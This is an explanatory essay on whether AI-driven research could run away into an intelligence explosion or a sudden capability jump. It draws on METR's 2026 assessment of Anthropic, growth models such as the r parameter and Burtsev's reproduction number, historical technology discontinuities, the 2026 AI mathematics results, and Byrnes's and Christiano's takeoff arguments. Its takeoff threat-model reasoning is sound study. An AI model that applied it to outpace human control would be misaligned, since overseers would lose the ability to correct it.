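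Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions, which Anthropic said were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

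The assessment has other weak points, most of which METR disclosed. The benchmarks are getting too easy for the best models, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

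Some evidence suggests that the result was not biased. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Anthropic's private figures were close to METR's. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

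METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has roughly doubled the rate of progress, it has probably sped up the researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

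She begins with the fact that models improve for two reasons: companies use more computing power to train them, and researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. If the growth in computing power hasn't changed, better methods must account for all of the acceleration. Let $s$ be the share of earlier progress that came from better methods, and let $a$ be the overall speed-up. Progress in methods must then be faster by a factor of

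$$m = 1 + \frac{a-1}{s}$$

By this calculation, doubling the overall rate of progress requires methods to improve 3 times as fast if they used to account for half of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they accounted for two-thirds. Cotra gives the same range of 2.5–3, then widens it to 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better methods takes labour, to think of ideas and write code, and computing power, to run experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, using a standard economic formula in which progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, improving methods 2–3 times as fast requires 4–9 times as much labour, because labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up.

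Finally, faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so each new one takes more work. The number of human researchers is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, the necessary increase in labour is about tenfold. She compares it to researchers living ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't help as much, because large teams lose time to coordination.

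The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If methods used to account for 60% of progress, and before adding anything for the lost easy discoveries, Cotra's steps give:

| Overall speed-up from AI | Speed-up in methods | Increase in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 4.0 | 16 |

The middle row assumes that AI is responsible for the whole acceleration. If AI is responsible for only 80% of it, the increase in labour falls to a little under five.

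The assumption about experiments matters just as much. If labour counts for two-thirds and experiments for one-third, the middle row needs only a fourfold increase in labour, but if the weights are reversed, it needs an almost sixteenfold increase. Researchers at Anthropic would also need less help from AI to get the same result if the company gave them more computing power for experiments than the earlier trend suggests.

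Cotra points out that her figure is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, but this is weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticized its staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, noting that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Ten is a reasonable guess for the labour multiplier, but three or fifteen would also fit the public evidence.

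### When the loop runs away

A large speed-up doesn't by itself lead to an explosion. That depends on whether AI improves faster than further improvements get harder to find.

Researchers often express this with a number called $r$. Let $S$ be the level of AI software, meaning how much AI can do with a fixed amount of computing power, and let $R$ be all the research anyone has done on it so far. If the software level doubles $r$ times whenever total research doubles, then

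$$S \propto R^{\,r}$$

One doubling of $S$ therefore requires total research to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. The next doubling starts from a total that is $2^{1/r}$ times as large, so it needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software is twice as good, it does research twice as fast. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is then

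$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

If $r = 2$ and researchers have done 100 units of work, the software level doubles when the total reaches about 141 and doubles again at 200. The first doubling takes about 41 units of new work and the second about 59, but the AI works twice as fast during the second, so it takes only about 71% as long. With $r = 0.7$, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last.

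If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones go like this:

| Doubling | $r = 2$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 4.2 | 6 | 8.1 |
| 3rd | 3.0 | 6 | 10.9 |
| 4th | 2.1 | 6 | 14.6 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 6 | 19.7 |

So the loop speeds up if $r$ is greater than 1 and slows down if $r$ is less than 1. With $r = 2$, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within about 20 months. Real software would reach some limit before then, and $r$ would fall as researchers ran out of good ideas.

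The condition is the same whether or not the AI understands itself. It would apply to an AI that redesigned its own weights from theory and to one that trained thousands of new models and kept the best. Self-understanding might raise $r$ by making improvements easier to find, but trial and error could also be enough to meet the condition.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that $r$ is probably above 1. One analysis found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every 8 months, and another that the cost of running such a model had halved about every 4 months. Forethought used 6 months for both. It then compared this rate of improvement with the growth in research effort, measured roughly by the number of researchers, and found that software had probably improved faster than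 effort had grown.

If research effort doubled every 9 months, for example, $r$ would be $9/6 = 1.5$. Forethought thinks the first AI able to do all AI research could then create far more advanced systems within months, even without new chips.

The estimate is uncertain. The 95% interval for the doubling time of training efficiency ran from 5 to 14 months. At 14 months, with research effort doubling every 9, $r$ would be about 0.64, and the loop would slow down. The data also come from years when researchers had more computing power each year, so some of the progress that the calculation attributes to their work may have come from the added computing power.

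### Are there enough chips for the experiments?

The most common objection is that AI researchers would run out of computing power for experiments. A company could have a million AI researchers with excellent ideas, but if it had only enough chips for 100 experiments a week, it couldn't test most of those ideas right away.

Cotra's formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If labour and experiments count equally and the number of experiments is fixed, software that is twice as good speeds up research by only $\sqrt{2}$. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, becomes

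$$2^{\,1/r-1/2}$$

and now the loop runs away only if $r$ is greater than 2. With $r = 1.5$, each doubling would take 79% as long as the last without the bottleneck, but 112% as long with it. If experiments were completely irreplaceable, extra labour would eventually add nothing at all.

Forethought answers that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method trains the same model with half the computing power, the company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. AI could also choose its experiments better. If one tested idea in 20 works today and better judgment raised this to one in 10, the company would get twice as many useful results from the same number of experiments. Choosing better experiments, however, depends on the kind of judgment that people at AI companies still supply.

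Neither remedy is certain to be enough. Some methods help small models but not large ones, so researchers have to run expensive tests at full size. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that better algorithms have historically depended on ever more computing power. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* grants that such bottlenecks exist but argues that none is decisive, so a period of much faster progress remains a real possibility. That seems fair, since under the formula with equal weights the loop is much slower but a runaway is still possible.

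Training time is another obstacle. An improvement can't help with research until it is part of a working model, and training a new model can take months. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this delay together with the other parts of the loop. His central quantity resembles the reproduction number of a disease:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi\, a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much a small improvement in AI could speed up research, $\chi$ is the fraction of that speedup left after testing and other delays in the company, and $\sigma$ is how much harder the next improvement becomes. If a small improvement could speed up research by 10%, half of that speedup is left, and the next improvement is 4% harder, then $\mathcal{R}$ is $0.05/0.04 = 1.25$, and each gain leads to a larger one. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.8, each gain leads to a smaller one and the effect dies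 out.

The delay between models limits how fast this can go. With $\mathcal{R} = 1.25$ and a six-month delay, an extra gain can grow by at most 25% every six months, however many researchers the company has. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the delay or raise $\mathcal{R}$.

Burtsev also shows that the loop could run away across the industry even if it wouldn't in any one company. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Together they reach 1.1, which is above the runaway threshold of 1. Hanson had similarly doubted that one isolated team could improve its tools fast enough to leave everyone else behind.

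### Has the loop already started to run away?

In September 2026, before METR's assessment came out, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and computing power. In their model, this requires each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the gain at about 9%, based on engineers' reports of their own productivity since coding agents appeared. Over a ten-point rise, a 9% gain per point would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times at 15%.

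They concluded that the loop could not yet sustain itself, but that it was getting stronger and might soon do so. If Cotra is right about tenfold labour, the true figure may be higher than their 9%.

METR's finding that progress has doubled doesn't settle this either. Burtsev's model allows fast progress without a runaway, for example when a company adds a lot of people or chips. It also allows a runaway that starts too slowly to notice. AI could have given Anthropic a large boost that fades as the next improvements get harder, or Anthropic could be in the early stages of an acceleration that continues by itself. A year of benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

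To tell them apart, researchers would need to track several generations of models and measure how much each one speeds up work on the next and how much harder that work has become. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish figures such as how fast their algorithms are improving and what share of technical advances comes from AI. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them.

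## Has technology, and AI in particular, advanced in jumps?

AI that speeds up its own development could still improve smoothly, with each model only a little better than the last. Sudden emergence would require a discontinuity, a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate. Other technologies have occasionally made such jumps. AI has had at least two episodes that looked like jumps to outsiders, and both were in fact partly sudden.

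### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump by how early it came. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a record that had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new invention now takes it to 800, the extra 200 units are worth 100 years of progress. Five of those years have passed, so the invention came 95 years early:

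$$\text{jump} = \frac{\text{new record} - \text{old record}}{\text{old rate per year}} - \text{years since the old record}$$

Computer chess had a small jump of this kind. A Swedish association rates chess programs by playing them against each other, and from 1984 to 2006 the best rating rose by about 58 points a year. Then it rose from about 2,935 to 3,238 in one year. That 303-point gain equaled about 5.2 years of progress at the earlier rate.

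AI Impacts dates this jump to 2007 and estimates it at a bit over five years of progress. Its later case study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates the jump to 2008 and estimates it at four years. The estimates probably differ because the dates are a year apart. The association had started testing some programs on a faster computer, which raised the average program's rating by about 120 points. Without those points, the jump shrinks to about two years.

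Computer chess made no sudden jump worth ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate between 1984 and 2018. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, programs took around 49 years to go from beginner level to beating the best human rating.

### Ten large jumps in history

AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the price of books. It found jumps of at least ten years in 20 of them and at least a hundred years in 15. Many of these came from patchy data, where nobody could say with confidence what the old trend was. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once:

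| Event | What jumped | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
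| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
| A ceramic called YBCO, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Several of these jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Sixteen years of gradual improvement then showed up in the record all at once. If the Wright brothers' first plane had had that range, its speed of 30 miles an hour would have put it only about six years ahead of the ships. Someone who followed both the speed and range of aircraft could have seen the jump coming.

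Nuclear weapons were different because they used a newly discovered source of energy. The United States also spent about $23 billion in today's dollars on developing them. Explosives had previously taken about a thousand years to become four times as powerful for their weight, but the first atomic bombs were thousands of times more powerful than TNT.

Other jumps happened because someone wanted one feature enough to sacrifice others. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds. Of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, 11 had a jump of a century or more. None of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job had one. Six trends is a small sample, but the pattern is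 a reason to be careful with any single AI benchmark, which may measure one feature of a system more than its usefulness.

AI Impacts found a large, clear jump in 32% of the trends it studied. It chose those trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so 32% is an upper limit on how common such jumps are.

### Would AI be an exception?

AI Impacts also reviewed the arguments that AI is more likely than other technologies to advance in jumps. It found none of them convincing, but called the question open.

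One argument for a sudden jump is Yudkowsky's comparison of humans, who build cities, with chimpanzees, who don't. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build cities. Engineers trying to produce that ability would probably build something slightly worse first. Another argument is that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm, so whoever found it would have nearly everything they needed at once. But people have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare.

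Software is also easy to copy, so the first advanced AI could soon be running on a huge number of machines. A new audio player is just as easy to copy, but it causes no jump because everyone already has a slightly worse one. The comparison holds only if slightly worse AI already exists, and the two sides disagree about that. AI Impacts accepts that copying would make an existing jump bigger.

The last argument for jumps is that machines' skills are uneven. By the time a car can drive safely everywhere, it may be far better than any human at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety might jump when such cars arrive. But machines usually take over parts of a job before all of it. For example, a car that brakes for bicycles is useful long before it can drive itself.

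### A less selective sample

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere estimated how often technologies advance in jumps. To avoid choosing technologies because they had jumped, he took 50 from a Wikipedia list, including aviation, candle making, condoms and the roller coaster. He judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24% of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 out of 50, or 8%.

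Sempere mostly read the Wikipedia article for each technology and used his judgment. He suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. A reply from AI Impacts allows a rough check. AI Impacts had measured eight of his 50 technologies and found large jumps in three, while Sempere had seen big jumps in seven. If his other judgments were about as reliable, his 12 big jumps would fall to about five, or 10% of the sample. The sample is also too small to give a precise rate, since 4 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 19%.

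These rates cover a technology's whole history, while sudden emergence concerns a jump at one particular point. Sempere estimated a yearly chance of about 1% for technologies that jump at all. For AI, he raised his estimates to a 30% chance that it is the jumping kind and 2% a year if so. The chance of a jump within a given 20 years is then

$$0.30 \times (1 - 0.98^{20}) \approx 0.10$$

or about 10%. He admitted that he had no principled way of choosing the numbers for AI. Even so, 10% is much higher than the "extremely low" base rate that AI Impacts started from, and too high to ignore when the consequences could be so large.

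The results of both studies depend on the measure chosen and on what counts as normal progress. The *Great Eastern* came 400 years early if ship sizes were expected to grow exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early compared with the even steeper growth of warships at the time. A commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* complained that people can pick the measure and time window to suit the story they want to tell.

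### Smooth errors and sudden abilities

In AI, the choice of measure can turn smooth progress into an apparent jump. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model has to get all of them right. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$:

| Chance of getting one step right | Ten-step task | Hundred-step task |
|---|---|---|
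| 80% | 11% | 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that improves from 80% to 95% on single steps goes from usually failing the ten-step task to usually completing it. The same improvement barely raises its success rate on the hundred-step task, where the big change comes later, as single-step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%.

This also holds for the error that training reduces. If $E$ is the negative logarithm of $p$, the chance of completing $n$ steps is $e^{-nE}$. A fall in $E$ from 0.22 to 0.05 would look like an ordinary part of a smooth curve, but it raises that chance from 11% to 60%.

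In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected dozens of tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small language models did little better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities "emergent" and said that nobody could have predicted them from the smaller models. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford answered that the scoring rules created most of the effect. On one large set of tests, over 92% of the claimed cases came from two all-or-nothing rules, under which a model that got four digits out of five right scored zero. When Schaeffer's group gave credit for how close an answer was, the same models' scores improved smoothly with size.

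Later work partly supported each side. OpenAI predicted how well GPT-4 would write short programs from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. In 2024, another group gave smaller models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would acquire the ability. But another team found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their training error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Some changes inside a network are also abrupt. For example, the circuit that continues "A B C A B" with C forms during a short stretch of training.

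Individual skills can appear suddenly even when prediction error falls smoothly. GPT-3, released in 2020, had about ten times as many weights as the largest earlier language model, which was only a few months old. Readers of Sempere's post mostly agreed that GPT-3's prediction error had followed the existing trend. One said it might still have jumped ahead at something more useful, such as writing code, but he doubted it.

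Partial credit also has limits as a measure. A program that is 95% correct is of little use to someone who needs a working one, so for that person the ability does arrive late and fast.

### What the broad trends look like

Averages over many tasks should smooth out these individual thresholds and reveal any jump in general ability. The research group Epoch AI found in late 2025 that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. The first year at the new rate therefore brings about 1.9 years of progress at the old rate, so on AI Impacts' measure it comes only about 0.9 years early. METR estimates that Anthropic has since roughly doubled its own pace. That would also be faster progress rather than a single jump, though it could matter a great deal.

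METR measures the length of software task that a model completes half the time, defining length as the time a skilled person would need. This length was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. That is nearly 11 doublings in 72 months, or one every 6.7 months. The best models then reached nearly five hours by November 2025, a doubling about every four months.

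By early 2026, METR's estimates of the length of task the best model could complete exceeded ten hours, but the margin of error was very wide because its test had too few tasks that long. This makes a jump harder to detect, since a test on which the best models already complete nearly every task would not show a large one.

### AlphaGo

A trend can look smooth to the few people who follow it and still surprise everyone else. A commenter on Sempere's post asked whether the growth of large ships had looked continuous to the Aztecs.

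The Go program AlphaGo was a surprise. Before it, the strongest programs could beat top professionals only with a head start of about four stones. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of those programs, guessed that winning without a head start might take another ten years. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

People who followed the research had more notice. In December 2014 AlphaGo's developers at DeepMind published a neural network that predicted 55% of expert players' moves and could beat an older program without looking ahead. By October 2015 AlphaGo had beaten the European champion 5–0, but DeepMind did not announce the result until January 2016.

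Go programs also improved quickly. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and its rating was about 960 points above the best of them. It gained almost 600 more points between October and March. The victory came about eight years earlier than Coulom had guessed.

But DeepMind had also used far more hardware than earlier developers. When it limited AlphaGo to a single graphics processor, the program's lead over its nearest rival fell to about 250 rating points, still enough to win about four games in five. One of Sempere's readers therefore described AlphaGo as a jump in resources, not technology. That seems only partly right, since 250 points is a substantial lead and earlier programs could not use graphics processors as well. Sempere notes in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* that AI Impacts had once listed Go ratings, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly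 important case to check.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI could help him get unstuck on a proof but almost certainly couldn't write the whole research paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 372 new mathematical results at once. Aaronson called it "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history" in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions, and a faster way to multiply large matrices.

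The public had seen weaker versions of this. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for May, 2026*, describes how an internal OpenAI model refuted a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, an internal version of OpenAI's next model produced ten more mathematical advances, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, a question that had been open for about 90 years.

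October's results came suddenly partly because of how OpenAI released them. Many of the papers are dated 23 September or later, so the company had them for up to two weeks before releasing them. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* had already announced that a new model had solved more than 100 open problems. Rumours of the Unique Games proof spread early enough for three computer scientists to rush out a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

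Yet the pace surprised even OpenAI's own mathematicians. The company began training the new model on 28 August, eight days before it solved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI called the model a "step-function improvement on many benchmarks", but it was describing its own product and did not publish scores that would let anyone estimate how many years of earlier progress the improvement equals.

Money explains some of the Navier–Stokes result. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. Willison (2026) calculates that the output from all the problems they attempted would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price.

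The problem was also closer to a solution than outsiders knew. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year using AI tools on related problems, and had a breakthrough in mid-August. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, but Scientific American reports that OpenAI's full solution followed a similar method.

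The October results are harder to explain by the amount of computation used. The average one took about as much as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Unlike AlphaGo's win, then, these results did not depend on an unusual amount of hardware at the time of the attempt, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computation went into training the model.

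A threshold probably explains much of the rest. Open problems are those that every mathematician who tried them has failed to solve, so a model slightly worse than the best mathematicians at everything might solve almost none of them, and a slightly better one could suddenly solve hundreds. A proof also has many steps that must all be right, so small gains in reliability can turn near-certain failure into frequent success, as in the hundred-step task.

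The size of the jump depends heavily on which earlier trend one assumes. A very crude measure is the number of results in OpenAI's announcements, which was one in May, ten in August and 372 in October. If the count had kept growing by three a month, it would have taken about ten years to get from ten to 372. If it had kept growing tenfold every three months, it would have taken less than five months, and the October release came less than three months ahead of that trend. Two earlier points can't show which trend is right, and the results vary enormously in difficulty.

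The pattern continued in November. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a generalized form of the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function all lie exactly on one line. AI had already proved a weaker version, which allowed the zeros to lie up to 3/8 of a unit from the line, so even this proof followed a recent partial result.

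Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, within hours of each other. Aaronson (2026) compares the two proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* and finds that Anthropic's gives a somewhat stronger bound. One company may have hurried its announcement because of the other, but both had models that could produce a proof. Less than three months after OpenAI reported its step change, a competitor had matched it on at least one of the hardest problems in the field, whereas in the original story of sudden emergence a single project leaps far ahead of everyone else.

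## Can either outcome be ruled out?

There are three ways to rule out an outcome: proving it impossible, showing that outcomes like it are too rare to worry about, and pointing to events that have already settled the matter.

Nobody has proved that either path is impossible. Because of known limits on proof and prediction, an AI can't foresee everything it will do, but those limits don't prevent it from understanding its own design well enough to improve it. Nor can anyone prove that trial and error must fail, because evolution produced human minds that way.

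How rare is rare enough depends on what is at stake. Suppose a precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a fraction $f$ of a loss $L$. It is worth taking if the chance of the loss is greater than

$$p = \frac{C}{fL}$$

A precaution that costs $10 billion and would prevent half of a $10 trillion loss breaks even if the chance of that loss is 0.2%. Sempere's rough estimate of a 10% chance of a large jump in AI within twenty years is fifty times higher, so a base rate like that can't justify ignoring the possibility.

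Events have already ruled out sudden emergence in its literal form, which starts from AI systems of little consequence. AI is well past that point. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago many computer scientists thought it wildly implausible that an AI would explode out of a hacker's basement. They expected warning signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving the most famous open problems in mathematics. He thinks those signs have now come.

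That is evidence against advanced AI arriving without any warning. But a different kind of AI could still look useless at first and then jump far above today's systems, which is roughly what Steven Byrnes expects.

### Byrnes's case for a jump

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes the human cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, that together run one general learning method. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after the human and chimpanzee lines split. Yet with that one design, humans invented farming, science and rockets, which had no obvious connection to life on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that general intelligence has a fairly simple core. He thinks this core is still undiscovered, because neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and none has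 led to a program that can do what the cortex does.

Byrnes expects the jump to be sudden because of how a brain-like system would learn. Language models become useful early by imitating what people have written, but a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did by playing against itself. The hard part for AlphaZero's developers was matching good human players, and going far past them took little extra effort. Byrnes thinks anything that could keep a brain-like system from superintelligence would also keep it from becoming useful.

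This is why Byrnes guesses that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" AI to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the same progress takes millions of person-years. Byrnes expects it to take at most two calendar years, and he wouldn't rule out it happening in a single training run.

He answers four objections:

- **Someone would have found it already.** Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made. But people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. The Riemann hypothesis also had a million-dollar prize and was still unsolved when he wrote.
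- **Language models will get there first.** He doesn't believe they ever will, but he doesn't argue for this in the essay and says he could be wrong.
- **It would just be another kind of machine learning.** He replies that learning methods can differ enormously in what they get from the same computing power. He expects this one to need less than a thousandth of what developers were using to train language models in 2022.
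- **Language models would discover it, so it would be part of gradual progress.** He expects them to remain research tools, like search engines. Even if he is wrong about that, he thinks the world after the discovery would be just as dangerous.

The cortex shows that some physical system can learn this way, but it is much weaker evidence that the method is simple enough to discover all at once, or that it differs much from what researchers already have. Some of Byrnes's readers think the cortex mainly builds a predictive model of the world, as language models do. Others point out that several quite different network designs perform about as well as the standard one, which suggests that scale matters more than design.

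Early versions of an invention also tend to work badly. Byrnes answers that a gradual path would need a bottleneck that let the new method do impressive things but held it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think what that would be. One possible bottleneck is the difficulty of training. Researchers could describe the basic design of language models in a short paper in 2017, but they then spent years finding out how to train it well. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replies that those years of improvement came from language models' reliance on huge amounts of data and computing power. He says a brain-like system would not share that reliance, but nobody can check this before the method exists.

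The falling price of computation does favour him. By one rough estimate, a training run with as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the price may fall to about $30,000 by 2030. Many small groups could then afford to experiment at that scale.

The system Byrnes describes would arrive suddenly, but it would be a learned system with opaque internals rather than a seed AI. Tests would also be less reliable, because a system that keeps learning might fail at a task when tested and work it out days later. Its ability to rewrite itself would matter little, since the critical jump would already have happened by the time it was good at AI research. If Byrnes is right, the early theorists correctly expected AI to arrive suddenly but were wrong to expect it to understand itself.

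### What 2026 did to his premises

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the proof came out, forecasters still expected it around 2035.

This partly supports Byrnes, who had used the problem to show that a solution can exist, and perhaps be elegant, even though many clever people have failed to find it. The first version of the proof was 17.4 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. That is a 99.6% reduction, but a 76,000-line proof is hardly simple, and its length also depends on how much mathematics Lean's library already contains.

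But a mathematician working with a language model produced the proof, and this weakens Byrnes's case more. He had written that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. At least in mathematics, they have passed that limit.

He could reply that mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answer. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and he includes much of AI research in that. But Byrnes's own standard for advanced AI is that it can found a company and build it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without any human help. Feedback on a business plan is slow and ambiguous, so a proof is weak evidence of whether language models will manage it. Even in mathematics and science, people still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies,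 according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

The proof also makes it more plausible that language models could discover the brain-like method themselves. The method might then arrive sooner than the 5 to 25 years Byrnes guessed in 2025, but the jump would start from a higher level, because the best existing AI would already be able to invent its successor.

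Byrnes's scenario requires language models to fall short for long enough and the new method to arrive suddenly. People disagree about whether language models will fall short. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, puts it above 50%. Suppose those are the chances that existing methods get there first, and that otherwise there is a 20% chance of a jump like the one Byrnes describes. The chance of his scenario is then $0.8 \times 0.2 = 16\%$ on Erdil's number and at most 10% on Kokotajlo's. The 20% chance of a jump is invented, but it would have to be very small for the result to be safe to ignore.

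### Slightly worse systems first

Christiano argues that advanced AI would arrive gradually because before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse. If the better system would transform the world, the slightly worse one should already be valuable enough for people to use widely. And with many companies looking for improvements, it would be surprising if they all missed an enormous one.

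In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output. On a gradual path, output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. At today's growth rate of about 3% a year, doubling takes around 23 years. Doubling in four years would require about 19% a year, so a gradual path would include several years of unusually fast growth before the first one-year doubling.

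Christiano never treated this as certain. He once put about 30% on a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it.

Yudkowsky went through the argument point by point in 2021 and brought up the Wright Flyer and the first nuclear pile. The pile shows how a small difference in a design can make a huge difference in what it does. In a pile of uranium, each neutron releases $k$ new ones on average, so one neutron leads to a total of

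$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

neutrons as long as $k$ is below 1. That comes to 10 when $k$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once $k$ passes 1, the reaction keeps growing by itself. A pile with $k = 0.99$ is only slightly worse than one with $k = 1.01$, but nobody could run a power station on it.

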